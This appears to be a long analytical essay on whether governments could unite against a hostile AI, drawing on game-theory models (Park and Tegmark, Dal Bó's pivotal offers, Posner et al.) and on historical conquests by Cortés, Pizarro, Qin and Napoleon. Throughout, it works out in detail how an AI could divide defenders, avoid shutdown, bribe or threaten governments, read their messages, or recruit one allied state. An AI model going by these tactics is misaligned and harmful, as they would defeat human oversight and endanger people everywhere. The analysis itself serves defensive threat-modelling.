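Against the weak attacker in the first column, moderate division helps. A united defence has five times the attacker's strength, but a single battle decides the war, and the defence loses it with probability 0.17. Three separate parts win only 62.5 percent of their battles, but the attacker has to get three battles ahead to win the war, while the defenders need to get only one ahead. With five parts, each battle is even and division no longer helps. With ten, each part is so weak that the war is about even.

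Against an attacker of equal strength, any division leaves the defenders worse off. Splitting into two parts helps against a single attacker only if the attacker has less than half the defenders' total strength. Park and Tegmark prove more generally that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent.

Survivors of a surprise attack would not know *s*. If they think the AI is equally likely to have a fifth of their strength or equal strength, a united defence wins with an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a defence split into three parts. Unity does better on average because dividing against a strong attacker lowers the chance of winning much more than uniting against a weak one does.

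A more general version of the model accounts for luck by adding a parameter for how often the weaker side wins a battle. If the stronger side nearly always wins, four defenders facing an attacker with a fifth of their total strength are almost certain to win the war, because each is slightly stronger than the attacker, while six defenders with the same total strength are almost certain to lose, because each is weaker.

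Another parameter gives an advantage to whoever fights on home ground. If it tripled the defenders' odds in every battle on their own territory, then against an equal attacker three parts would do as well as one, at 0.50, and two parts would do better, at 0.56. Buterin's filters and secure networks would be such a home advantage, so they would reduce the disadvantage of division if they worked.

Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful for a war with an AI. The defenders fight one at a time, although several governments could attack at once. The attacker does not grow stronger when it wins, but an AI that captured factories would. A beaten defender can recover, whereas a government killed by a disease cannot. Setting *n* to 1 lets the defenders win the war as soon as they are one battle ahead, which is too generous to them if the AI has copies elsewhere. A higher *n* would make the AI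 harder to finish off, but it would also split the AI's strength, even though its copies might fight together.

The model also takes as given how many parts the defenders are divided into, and it leaves out the danger of a decapitation strike. If governments put all their forces under a joint command after the first attack, the AI would have a single command to destroy in a second attack. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on targets and timing while each keeps its own authority to act, though this arrangement would be slower and easier to break up.

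In the second half of their model, Park and Tegmark let a larger coalition form only if every member agrees to bear a fixed cost of joining. A member agrees if the rise in the chance of victory, multiplied by the value it places on victory, exceeds that cost. Against an equally strong attacker, uniting three parts raises the chance from 0.33 to 0.50, so a government that valued victory at 100 units would accept a cost of up to about 17. But a government that believed the attacker had only a fifth of the defenders' strength would expect uniting to lower the chance of victory. It would refuse to join whatever the cost, and its refusal alone would stop the coalition.

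A government that cares mainly about the next few months will also undervalue victory, since most of the benefits come later. Early, credible information about the attacker is therefore useful beyond targeting, because survivors who learn how strong the AI is are more likely to see a reason to join forces.

### Nobody can surrender for humanity

A government can end a war by giving up. When Japan's emperor announced his country's surrender in August 1945, most of the millions of Japanese troops abroad laid down their arms because they accepted his authority. No person or body has such authority over humanity, so no one could surrender for all of it. When the French government signed an armistice with Germany in June 1940, General Charles de Gaulle continued the war from London, and Britain, which had its own government, also fought on.

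An AI that needs people's work would face a serious obstacle because no one can surrender for all of humanity. It could not get the world's miners, engineers and power-station crews to work for it by frightening one leader into signing a document. It would have to deal with each country, and perhaps with groups inside each country. Getting nine governments to accept its terms would be hard for the same reason as disabling nine centres at once, although governments that saw each other give in would not decide independently.

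If an AI wants everybody dead, surrender makes no difference. An AI that only wants to be safe from shutdown might need agreement from just the few centres of power able to reach its machines. In AI 2027, power is so concentrated in the leading American and Chinese projects that, as Kokotajlo notes, a deal between them would exclude the rest of the world.

A war could also continue after both sides would rather end it, because nobody can sign an agreement for all of humanity. If an AI offered to stop fighting in return for a guarantee that nobody would try to shut it down, each government could promise this only for itself. The AI might conclude that it would be safe only when every centre that could harm it was gone.

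In the discussion below Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis argued that people cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they cannot check whether it is keeping its side or force it to. If they asked it for tools to check with, it would rig them. Davidson thought deals were more feasible, at least those in which people offer an AI resources in return for its help. He pointed out that a few people could make such an offer without the agreement of all humanity, and could rely on courts and laws to make it credible.

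A few signatories are enough for an agreement with an AI if they promise only money or computers that they own, because they can keep that promise whatever everyone else does. They can't guarantee that nobody will attack the AI, because any government outside the agreement could still do so. People could therefore trade for an AI's help more easily than they could make peace with it.

A government can still surrender on its own behalf. If it expects other governments to give in, it has a reason to surrender first, while the AI still needs its cooperation and might offer something in return.

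## How an attacker can divide a group of defenders

An attacker can use divide and rule to defeat a group of defenders who are stronger and know it, even if none of them is foolish or treacherous. The attacker only has to make each defender better off staying out of the fight, even though all of them would be better off fighting together. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have worked out several ways to do this, mostly with employers, dictators and rival states in mind.

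### Making it risky to resist alone

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) classify these tactics by the kind of cooperation the attacker wants to prevent. One kind is the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who waits for it alone catches nothing.

Suppose two states can defeat an attacker only if both resist. If they do, each gains 9. A state that resists alone loses 1, and a state that stays out gets 0. If a state thinks the other will resist with probability *x*, its expected payoff from resisting is 9*x* − (1 − *x*), so it should resist whenever *x* is above 0.1.

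According to Posner and colleagues, the attacker's tools include bribes, penalties and the sabotage of communication. In this example, a bribe of 4 for staying out raises the confidence a state needs to resist from 0.1 to 0.5. A penalty that increases a lone resister's loss from 1 to 9 has the same effect. Cutting the lines between the two capitals, or forging messages on them, lowers *x* itself. It is then sensible for a state to stay out, and a neighbour that expects this has less reason to resist. Before any attack, the two states could protect themselves by making commitments that are hard to reverse, such as stationing troops on each other's territory.

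The other kind of cooperation is a prisoners' dilemma that repeats indefinitely. In any round, each side gains by cheating, and only the prospect of future cooperation restrains it. Suppose two governments share intelligence about an AI, and each gains 2 a month. Either could gain 3 once by betraying the other, after which the sharing would end for good. Each does better by cooperating as long as the chance that the partnership lasts another month is above one third. If an attacker offers a one-off bribe of 2 for betrayal, that chance has to be above 60 percent. Rumours that the partnership is about to end would also weaken cooperation, as would a war that everyone expects to be over in weeks.

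### Threatening to enrich a rival

A ruler can rob several groups at once without paying any of them to accept it. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier explained how in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), with dictators such as Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire in mind. In their model, two groups could overthrow the ruler together. If one proposes a revolt, the ruler threatens to take most of what it owns and give much of it to the other. The other group would rather take the money than join the revolt. The first group foresees this, so neither revolts and the ruler never has to carry out his threat.

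The tactic works best for rulers with money from foreign aid or minerals, and against groups that care little about the future. Highly productive groups are harder to buy off. An AI could similarly threaten each of India and Pakistan with enriching the other, but this would work only if both believed it could take wealth from one and give it to the other. In the first hours of an attack, it might have little to give.

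Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested a related tactic on students at an American and an Australian university. Each group had one leader and two responders. When a leader robbed one responder, the victim lost 6, of which the leader kept 2, the other responder received 1, and 3 was destroyed. The robbery failed only if both responders paid to challenge it. When groups changed every round and responders could not communicate, leaders tried to rob somebody 92.5 percent of the time in the later rounds.

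When the same people played together repeatedly, leaders punished responders who had taken their money and still sided with the victim. One set of eight-round games included nine that leaders went on to dominate after only the favoured responder had challenged the first robbery. In eight of those nine, the leader made that responder the next victim. When Cason and Mui reshuffled the responders' labels every round, so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, the share of robberies that both responders challenged rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. A government that has accepted an attacker's favours may therefore be more willing to help the victim if it can do so secretly, for instance by passing on intelligence.

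### Wedges between states

In political science, a wedge strategy is an attempt to split an alliance or stop one from forming. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the most effective wedges use selective accommodation, which means giving one potential opponent concessions to keep it out of the fight. Both attackers and defenders do this. In the late 1930s Britain tried to accommodate Italy to have one fewer enemy, and in 1939 Germany reached an agreement with the Soviet Union before invading Poland. A state that accepts gets an immediate gain and avoids a war it might lose.

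In a later book, *The Power to Divide*, Crawford examines eight attempts from the two world wars, of which four succeeded and four failed. Eight chosen cases do not give a reliable success rate, and some of the successes were temporary. Germany kept the United States neutral from 1914 to 1916, but the United States entered the war against it in 1917. The Soviet Union's agreement with Germany lasted less than two years before Germany invaded. The best protection against a wedge is probably for the target to ask what would happen to it after the attacker had beaten everyone else. The other defenders can also match the attacker's offer, if they have the means.

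Some dividers use threats instead of concessions. In a discussion summarised in CNA's *How to think about wedge strategy* (2022), Crawford distinguished reward-based wedges from coercive ones, which put opponents under heavy pressure. Coercion can backfire by driving the opponents closer together. Izumikawa, another political scientist, agrees that dividers usually prefer rewards but finds that they turn to coercion when they face a grave threat and have too little to offer. An AI that expected people to shut it down within days could be in that position. Its threats would also show the governments that they had a common enemy.

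### Leaving the fight to others

According to Crawford, a successful wedge can lead a state to join the attacker, hide, or pass the buck. A state passes the buck when it leaves the fighting to others who are also in danger. It may do this without any offer from the attacker, because it shares in a victory whether or not it helped.

Suppose nine states face an attacker and will win if at least five resist. Victory is worth 10 to each of the nine, and each state that resists loses 1. If exactly five resist, they end up with 9 each while the other four get 10, so every state would rather be one of the four. A state gains by resisting only if exactly four others do, because with fewer the defence still fails, and with more it succeeds anyway. Five states that have agreed to fight can stay together, because each knows that the war would be lost if it left. Without such an agreement, all nine may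 wait for others to resist.

In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued that buck-passing depends on how governments expect a war to go. If they think defending is easier than attacking, they expect the first victim to hold out and wear the attacker down, so they see little harm in waiting. Britain, France and the Soviet Union behaved roughly like this towards Germany in the 1930s. If governments think attacking is easier, they fear that an ally's defeat would soon lead to their own, so they tie themselves to their allies unconditionally. In 1914 such ties drew the great powers into a war that had begun as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

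The air filters and secure networks that Vitalik Buterin recommends against an AI could therefore make a government feel safe enough to leave the counter-attack to others. Fear of a very fast AI would do more to bring governments together, but if one of them blamed the wrong state, it might drag its allies into a war with that state.

An attacker can encourage buck-passing by dealing with its victims one at a time and assuring the rest that they are safe. Park and Tegmark describe a milder version among digital artists. In 2022, many of them thought the threat from image generators was exaggerated and decided to wait. The programs improved greatly within a year, and these artists were unprepared. Park and Tegmark conclude that current victims need future victims to see that the danger is serious and close. For governments, that means learning early what happened to the first country attacked.

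### Buying off defenders cheaply

An attacker that has to pay its opponents can pay less by dealing with each one separately. Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, show this for a defendant facing several plaintiffs when a lawsuit has fixed costs. Suppose three plaintiffs could each win 10, and the lawsuit costs 12 however many take part. If they share that cost, each gains 6, or 18 in total.

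The defendant offers the first slightly more than 6, which is more than that person could gain even if all three sued. The other two would then pay 6 each in costs and gain only 4 each, so the defendant offers the second slightly more than 4. The third would lose money by suing alone, so settles for almost nothing. In total, the defendant pays little more than 10 for claims that were jointly worth 18. Che and Spier find that the problem gets worse with more plaintiffs and when the offers come one after another. The plaintiffs can do better by arranging payments among themselves. Defence against an AI would also have fixed costs, such as satellites and secure communications, and each state that left would increase the share of these costs that the others had to pay.

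Dal Bó (2004) describes an even cheaper method in *Bribing Voters*. In his example, a property developer wants to buy a green area that belongs to three neighbours. The sale would harm all three, and it goes ahead if at least two vote for it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the harm if that neighbour's vote is decisive. All three vote yes. The sale would have passed even if one of them had voted no, so no vote was decisive and the developer pays only three pennies.

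The same kind of promise, a pivotal offer, works against the nine states. The attacker pays each state 0.1 to stand aside and promises it a further 11 if that choice proves decisive, which happens only if exactly four others resist. The table gives a state's payoff from each choice.

| Other states that resist | Payoff from resisting | Payoff from standing aside without the offer | Payoff from standing aside with the offer |
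|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 5 to 8 | 9 | 10 | 10.1 |

With the offer, standing aside is better in every row, so all nine states stand aside, whatever they expect the others to do. One extra resister would not change the outcome, so no state's choice is decisive and the attacker never has to pay the 11. The attacker wins the war for 0.9 in total, and each state gets 0.1 instead of the 9 it would have had if all had resisted. With ordinary bribes for standing aside, the attacker would have had to pay five states more than 9 each, or over 45 in total.

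The attacker could even leave three states out. If the other six accepted, at most three would resist, and none of the six could have changed the result alone.

### What would defeat the pivotal offer

Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps its promises, as a big company might if it expects to deal with successive legislatures for decades. Suppose a government thinks the attacker would pay the 11 with probability *b*. If four others resist, standing aside is worth 0.1 + 11*b*, so the offer remains irresistible only if *b* is above about 0.81. A less trusted attacker could promise more. If governments thought it had a 50% chance of paying, a promise of 18 would be enough. But if exactly four states resisted, the attacker would owe 18 to each of the other five, and a larger debt makes it less likely to pay.

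Even if all nine defenders dismissed the large promise, each would stand aside for the token payment it still expected unless it saw at least an 11 percent chance that its own choice would be decisive. A government that is sure of either victory or defeat sees a smaller chance than that. An attacker can therefore gain by persuading each defender that the others have already given in. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* describes how the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury. A juror who believes this thinks that their own vote hardly matters and will sell it for less.

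A few states that would resist whatever the attacker promised can greatly increase the total it has to offer. If there were four such states, each of the other five would decide the outcome by standing aside, and the attacker would owe them 55.5 in total. If there were only three, the other six would again stand aside for 0.1 each.

In Dal Bó's model, talking to each other does not help the defenders, because even if all nine promised to resist, each would still gain by breaking its word. Talking did help the students in Cason and Mui's experiments. Private messages between responders reduced leaders' attempts at robbery from 92.5 to 75.3 percent, even though groups changed every round. Some students were apparently willing to lose money to stop a robbery, and the messages helped them find each other. Both responders resisted in 48 to 70 percent of cases when both had said they would, but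 in at most 4 percent when the favoured responder had not said so.

The leaders in the experiment knew about these messages but could not read them. An AI inside government networks might read them and could then punish whoever was willing to help. The leaders made ordinary offers, which a generous person could refuse at a small loss, but a pivotal offer might be harder to refuse.

When states deal with each other repeatedly, defenders can punish one that stood aside last time, but an attacker can also punish one that resisted. In the experiment, leaders in repeated games without messages attempted robbery in 67 to 88 percent of rounds, depending on how the groups were arranged. When messages were added, the rate fell below 45 percent in the best case, in which the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds. Governments have dealt with each other for much longer than that, but after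 a single decisive war they would have no later chance to punish anyone.

A binding pact would work better than talk if governments signed it before the attacker made its offers. Suppose each of the nine deposited 11, which it would forfeit by standing aside. The attacker would then have to pay at least six slightly more than 10 each, or over 60 in total. Dal Bó notes that such a pact requires members with enough money and somebody to enforce it, and suggests that legislators may form disciplined parties partly for this reason. Among states, nobody could reliably collect a deposit from a nuclear-armed member.

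Concealing who resisted would also help the defenders. If the attacker could see only whether the resistance as a whole had failed, it could not reward individual states for decisive choices. It would have to promise five states more than 9 each if the resistance failed, and then keep that promise. A government could hide some kinds of resistance, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but could hardly hide sending an army.

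Openness also has an advantage, because voters can punish a government that stands aside. If the punishment took 5 from each government, the attacker would have to pay six of them more than 4 each, or over 24 in total. Secrecy is the better protection in this example, but openness would be better if voters felt strongly enough. Dal Bó adds that openness helps only if voters are well informed. An AI that misled them could get them to punish the governments that resisted.

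The offer is no longer cheap if one resister is enough to defeat the attacker. Each state would then be decisive whenever all the others stood aside, so the attacker would have to pay all nine more than 9 each, or over 81 in total. In Dal Bó's model, a committee can protect itself by changing its voting rule so that the briber needs every vote. Governments cannot vote on how many of them it takes to defeat an AI, but they can reduce the number by preparing forces and methods that work without allies.

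Wars also have no official vote count. Nobody would know beforehand that exactly five states were enough, and afterwards the attacker and a disappointed state could disagree about whether its absence had been decisive. A government that expected such a dispute would value the promise less. The exact trick may be hard to use in a war, but a looser version would not be. An attacker could tell each government that resistance will probably fail whatever it does, and that it will be well rewarded if its staying out turns out to have mattered.

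### One willing ally

So far the attacker has only needed states to stay out. It may also want one of them to help. If each of *n* centres would independently accept an alliance with probability *q*, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

When *q* is 0.1, the chance that at least one centre defects is 61 percent with nine centres and 99.5 percent with fifty. Adding centres makes it harder for the attacker to disable them all but easier to find an ally among them. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each centre, its chance of disabling all of them falls from 39 percent with nine centres to 0.5 percent with fifty. To keep the chance of any defection below 10 percent, each of nine centres would have to refuse about 85 times out of 86.

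The formula probably overstates the danger in some respects. Governments watch each other, and they could all refuse such an alliance because they share a strong aversion to it. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.2 for everyone or zero for everyone. Its average is still 0.1, but the chance of finding an ally among nine falls to 0.43.

The attacker also takes a risk each time it asks. Suppose it approaches the nine one at a time, each government that refuses has an even chance of warning the others, and they all refuse once warned. The attacker's chance of finding an ally is then only about 18 percent. It could improve its odds by starting with the government most likely to agree, perhaps one that is losing a war or fears a coup. It might also approach companies, or factions within a government, which would increase *n*.

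How much one ally helps the AI depends on what the AI lacks. If it mainly wants to avoid being shut down, a single host that keeps its computers running may be enough. A nuclear-armed host would offer the best shelter, because other states would hesitate to bomb data centres on its territory. A weaker host would have to keep the arrangement secret. An AI that needs protection might have to meet a strong partner's demands, whereas negotiators ordinarily look for weak partners because they ask for less.

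An AI that needs computing power to keep growing has fewer potential allies. Many countries could run some copies of it, but few have enough advanced chips to run it at scale or train a stronger version. The United States and China would be the most useful allies. Even they might not be enough in a long war, because to keep expanding its industry the AI would also need new chips from factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan.

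Gaining an ally would also leave the other centres in place. If any one of them could destroy the AI's machines, it would still have to disable, deter or buy off all of them. The allied government might not control its own territory, since engineers who rejected the alliance could sabotage the data centres from inside.

An ally can nevertheless make it much easier to divide the rest. In the nine-state example, the attacker needs five states to stand aside. If one state joins the attacker and its help raises the number of resisters needed to defeat the attacker to six, the attacker has to keep only three of the remaining eight out of the war.

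## Conquests won through local allies, and peoples that held out

In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish and Portuguese forces defeated much larger opponents with help from some of those opponents' neighbours and subjects. Kokotajlo (2020) used these conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. But other peoples held out against the Spaniards for generations, and some of them had no central ruler.

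### Three conquests by small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He won allies among peoples who resented the Aztec empire, entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. In 1520 the city's people rose against the Spaniards and drove them out, inflicting heavy losses. The Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and besieged the capital the next year. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés then had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of the army that took the city.

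Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. He ambushed the victor, the emperor Atahualpa, and gave orders through him for months before killing him and taking the capital, Cuzco, with Inca allies. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, some from enemies with more cannon. According to Macao News, the Portuguese found few buyers for the cloth, mirrors and bells they brought, and did better with naval guns and alliances with local rivals.

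Kokotajlo attributes these successes to somewhat better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process. People obey whoever they expect others to obey, so each victory brings the winner allies for the next battle. If every victory doubled an army, eight victories would turn 500 men into 128,000, but an attacker with a 90 percent chance of winning each battle would have only a 43 percent chance of winning all eight.

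Kokotajlo took his figures from Wikipedia, and most of them match the ones historians usually give. The sizes of the native armies are uncertain because nobody counted them and Spanish writers had reasons to exaggerate. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, but his own figures for the final battle imply between a 600th and a 160th. He also gives too early a date, 1513, for the completion of Albuquerque's plan to control the ocean's trade. Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year, which left the Red Sea open to his rivals, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

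A more basic objection is that the Spaniards conquered much less than the story suggests. A reader of *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up post by Kokotajlo, argued that Cortés and Pizarro destroyed two young and very unpopular empires, and that most people in the Americas came under European control much later. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the locals lost the ability to expel the invaders. If they had lost it by 1521, it mattered little that Spanish officials took another century to reach every village.

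### Disease and the withdrawn caveat

Several readers objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of European diseases, especially smallpox. One of them, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that an epidemic had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, which started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. He also noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had more resistance to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that even a loss of 90 percent would have left the empires about a thousand times stronger than the invaders, but added that such conquests may be possible only "in times of chaos & disruption".

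He then published predictions about what he would find in William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of both conquests, and read the histories. Prescott describes smallpox ravaging Tlaxcala as well as Tenochtitlan, and Cortés controlling the Aztec empire through its captive emperor for months before the disease arrived. Kokotajlo concluded that without smallpox Cortés would still have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning, and possibly more than 50 percent. After reading three histories in all, he withdrew the caveat.

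The withdrawal seems premature. Cortés lost everything he had gained in Tenochtitlan before smallpox reached the city in the autumn of 1520. The disease then killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor, and Cortés began the successful siege the following spring. A chance of winning that might be anywhere above 10 percent is also quite compatible with disease having decided the war. Albuquerque's conquests are better evidence for Kokotajlo's view because no epidemic helped him, though he captured ports rather than empires.

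Smallpox killed Cortés's native allies as well as his enemies, but spared most Spaniards, many of whom had caught it as children. These losses made it harder for the allies to challenge him later. An AI that released an engineered disease would have the same advantage over any people who had helped it.

### Seizing a ruler and recruiting his enemies

Cortés and Pizarro both seized a ruler and recruited allies among that ruler's enemies. Seizing a ruler works best against a centralised state, because a captive ruler is useful only if his people keep obeying him. Recruiting allies requires people who would rather see their neighbour or overlord defeated, and an attacker can find them in an empire or among independent peoples.

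Taking the ruler hostage helped the Spaniards more in Peru than in Mexico. Inca commanders held back for fear that the Spaniards would kill Atahualpa, and his subjects collected a huge ransom for him. Kokotajlo counts this continued obedience among the Incas' worst mistakes. In Mexico, holding Moctezuma worked for about seven months, until the Aztecs stopped obeying him, chose Cuitláhuac as ruler and expelled the Spaniards. Cortés eventually won because of his local allies.

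Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Atahualpa's capture, later tried the method on peoples without an emperor. Between 1539 and 1542 he led some 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States, seizing one chief after another. Each captive got him food and porters, but only until he reached the next chief's land. De Soto and about half his men died on the expedition, and Spain gained no territory from it. The expedition also found no gold, so Spain had less reason to send more soldiers.

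Many small powers can still fall quickly if some of them help the invader. Nine kingdoms shared the island of Tenerife when a Spanish force landed in 1494. Four sided with the Spaniards. The other five won the first major battle but surrendered within about two years. Humanity has many rival governments, so it resembles Tenerife more than the Inca empire.

The Spaniards' allies had their own aims. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall, pointed out that many native peoples were already looking for partners against the strongest local power when the Spaniards arrived. In a sense, the Tlaxcalans used Cortés to defeat the Aztecs. Spain later broke its treaties and ruled the whole region, but Tlaxcala kept a privileged position within the colony, and the Spaniards governed many areas through existing local elites. Allying with the invader could therefore be a reasonable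 choice for a people that expected to be conquered anyway.

### Why the Spaniards' quarrels did not save the Aztecs and Incas

The conquerors were badly divided too. Cortés had defied his superior, the governor of Cuba, who sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Pizarro's men fought a civil war in Peru, and Albuquerque's predecessor once had him arrested. Kokotajlo and his readers wondered why no native ruler played the invaders off against each other.

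Some defenders tried to find allies among the invaders. Bernal Díaz, a soldier who served under Cortés, wrote that Moctezuma secretly sent gifts to Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force from Cuba. But Cortés reached Narváez first, bribed some of his men, surprised the rest at night and added the survivors to his own army. Manco Inca, who ruled an independent Inca state in the mountains after rebelling against the Spaniards, sheltered several fugitives from the losing side of their civil war. They taught his men to ride and use European weapons, then murdered him, hoping for a royal pardon. In the Indian Ocean, some Portuguese changed sides and fought against Albuquerque.

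Native rulers had little to offer a Spaniard who changed sides. They could give him gold and land, but not the king's pardon, a legal title or a passage home. Most could talk to the Spaniards only through interpreters the Spaniards controlled. The Spaniards were also few, lived close together and watched each other. Kokotajlo expects competing AIs to coordinate well enough to conquer people. But people would have more to offer an AI than Moctezuma could offer Narváez, since they own the computers it runs on.

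Rivalry among the invaders can even make things worse for the defenders. Cortés had reason to hurry because another Spaniard might take Mexico first. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* argues that rival AIs might strike early for the same reason.

The attackers also knew better what they were doing. Before he sailed, Pizarro had spoken to Cortés. As far as Kokotajlo could find, the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs. The Aztecs had excellent messengers and knew of Cortés's arrival almost at once, but they learned how to fight cavalry and cannon only by losing battles.

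### Peoples without a central ruler

The reader who doubted the extent of the Spanish conquest also claimed that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya because they "were already more fragmented and therefore more resilient". The Mapuche of southern Chile are an even better-known example. The table compares both peoples with the empires and with Tenerife.

| Defender | Political organisation | Main period of conquest | Other likely influences |
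|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs | Empire with many resentful subjects | 1519 to 1521 | Smallpox, a strong rival next door |
| Incas | Centralised empire | 1532 to 1572, though Cuzco fell in 1533 | Epidemic, civil war |
| Tenerife | Nine kingdoms | 1494 to 1496 | Small island, disease |
| Maya of northern Yucatán | About sixteen provinces | 1527 to 1546 | Little gold or silver |
| Itza Maya | One small kingdom | Until 1697 | Remote forest |
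| Mapuche | Independent clans | 1550 to 1883 | Rivers and forest, distance from Peru |

The Maya of northern Yucatán are a fairly good example of a people who were harder to conquer because they had no single ruler. The Spaniards needed three campaigns over nearly twenty years, partly because the submission of one province did not bind the others. However, several provinces helped the invaders. The conquest was also slow because the region had no precious metals and so attracted fewer soldiers than Mexico or Peru.

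The Itza, the last independent Maya kingdom, are a poor example of decentralised resistance because they had a king and a capital, Nojpetén, on an island in a lake. Cortés visited Nojpetén in 1525, but the kingdom survived, mainly because it lay deep in a forest without roads. In the 1690s the governor of Yucatán had a road cut to the lake and a warship built on its shore. His soldiers took the capital in one morning in March 1697, though many people fled into the forest and resistance continued for years.

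The Mapuche had no king. Clans chose war leaders when they needed them, and a leader's authority ended with the war. In 1553 a force under Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had served the Spaniards as a groom, killed Pedro de Valdivia, the governor of Chile. The Spaniards killed Lautaro four years later, and other leaders continued the fight. In an uprising that began in 1598, the Mapuche destroyed every Spanish city on the mainland south of the Biobío river or forced the Spaniards to abandon it.

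Spanish priorities explain part of this. Southern Chile was far away and less rewarding than Peru, and from 1641 Spain largely accepted the Biobío as a frontier. But the Spaniards wanted the region enough to found cities and open gold mines there, and in the seventeenth century they paid for a standing army in Chile with silver from Peru. The rain, forests and rivers of the south also helped the defenders by making cavalry less useful. The peoples farther north submitted much sooner. Some of them had already lived under Inca rule, which suggests that habits of obedience made conquest easier, but their land was also drier and more open.

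Time may have helped the Mapuche as much as decentralisation did. They adopted horses, used long pikes against cavalry and found out when Spanish forts were short of men. One lost battle did not end the war, so they had decades to learn, whereas the Aztecs had two years.

Their division also had disadvantages. Thousands of Mapuche fought for Spain at one time or another, and Spanish officials had to hold a long series of peace meetings because no leader could make a promise for every clan. Between 1861 and 1883 the Chilean army occupied the territory by advancing its forts in stages, supported by railways, the telegraph and modern rifles. An attacker that can take one district after another does not need anyone to surrender, so against an AI that could do the same, the lack of a single ruler would delay defeat but not prevent it.

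### How Qin divided its rivals

The Aztecs and Incas knew almost nothing about their attackers, but states that had dealt with each other for centuries were not necessarily better at uniting against a conqueror. From 656 BC, several Chinese states fought, traded and made alliances without a common ruler. For over three centuries, every state that tried to dominate the others failed. But by 221 BC Qin, a western state, had conquered them all. Hui explains how in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004).

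Qin's rise began with reforms in 356 BC. Qin replaced nobles with appointed officials, gave land to every registered man and took much of the harvest in tax. It also conscripted soldiers, rewarding them for victory and punishing them harshly for desertion. Qin started 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers from 356 to 221 BC, up from 11 of 161 in the previous three centuries. It took nearby territory first and used that territory as a base for the next campaign.

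Qin's neighbours saw the danger and developed a policy of uniting the weaker states, but they seldom followed it. The six main ones fought each other for land in 27 of those 95 wars. Until about 288 BC, Qin was not clearly the greatest threat, because its rival Qi looked at least as strong. Qin then used the idea of a common defence to turn other states against Qi, and an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC. By the time Qin was clearly the main danger, the other states had badly weakened each other.

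Qin also worked to split the alliances that did form. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) if he broke with Qi. He did, but Qin handed over only 6 li. The king attacked Qin in anger, without Qi's help, and lost. In 279 BC Qin wanted to invade Chu again and asked another neighbour, Zhao, for peace to avoid fighting on two fronts, and Zhao agreed. After an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin in 247 BC, Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him and the alliance fell apart.

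Hui counts only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars of expansion. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances and lost to the other three. The allies did much better than Qin's victims did overall, since Qin won 47 of the 51 wars. States may have allied mainly when they had a good chance of winning, so the comparison probably overstates how much allying helped. Still, the states of ancient China seem to have suffered more from allying too rarely than from their alliances failing in battle.

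Qin's success also shows that an attacker can win agreements even if it isn't trustworthy. After Qin openly cheated Chu, other rulers kept making agreements with it because each faced an immediate danger or saw an immediate gain. An AI with a record of broken promises might still find a government desperate enough to accept its next offer.

From 230 BC Qin conquered its six main rivals one by one. The last was Qi, which had largely stood aside while the others fell. The philosopher Mencius had expected that a man with no taste for killing would unify China, according to The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008).

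### Why the last coalitions against Napoleon held

Europe also had would-be conquerors, but none united it. Hui argues that early modern European rulers often hired mercenaries and paid for wars by borrowing heavily and selling public offices, which raised armies quickly but later weakened the state. Vidal Pérez (2024), in *Comparative analysis of the international systems of Ancient China and Modern Europe*, looks to geopolitics for the explanation instead. Revolutionary and Napoleonic France came closest, with conscription and an administration much more like Qin's.

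Between 1792 and 1809 France defeated five coalitions, usually by beating one member and making a separate peace with it. Napoleon was good at keeping states from uniting against him. In late 1805 he promised Hanover to Prussia, which had been about to join the war against him. A few months later he offered it to Britain. Prussia went to war when it found out, but Austria had already made peace, and the French destroyed the Prussian army before Russian help arrived.

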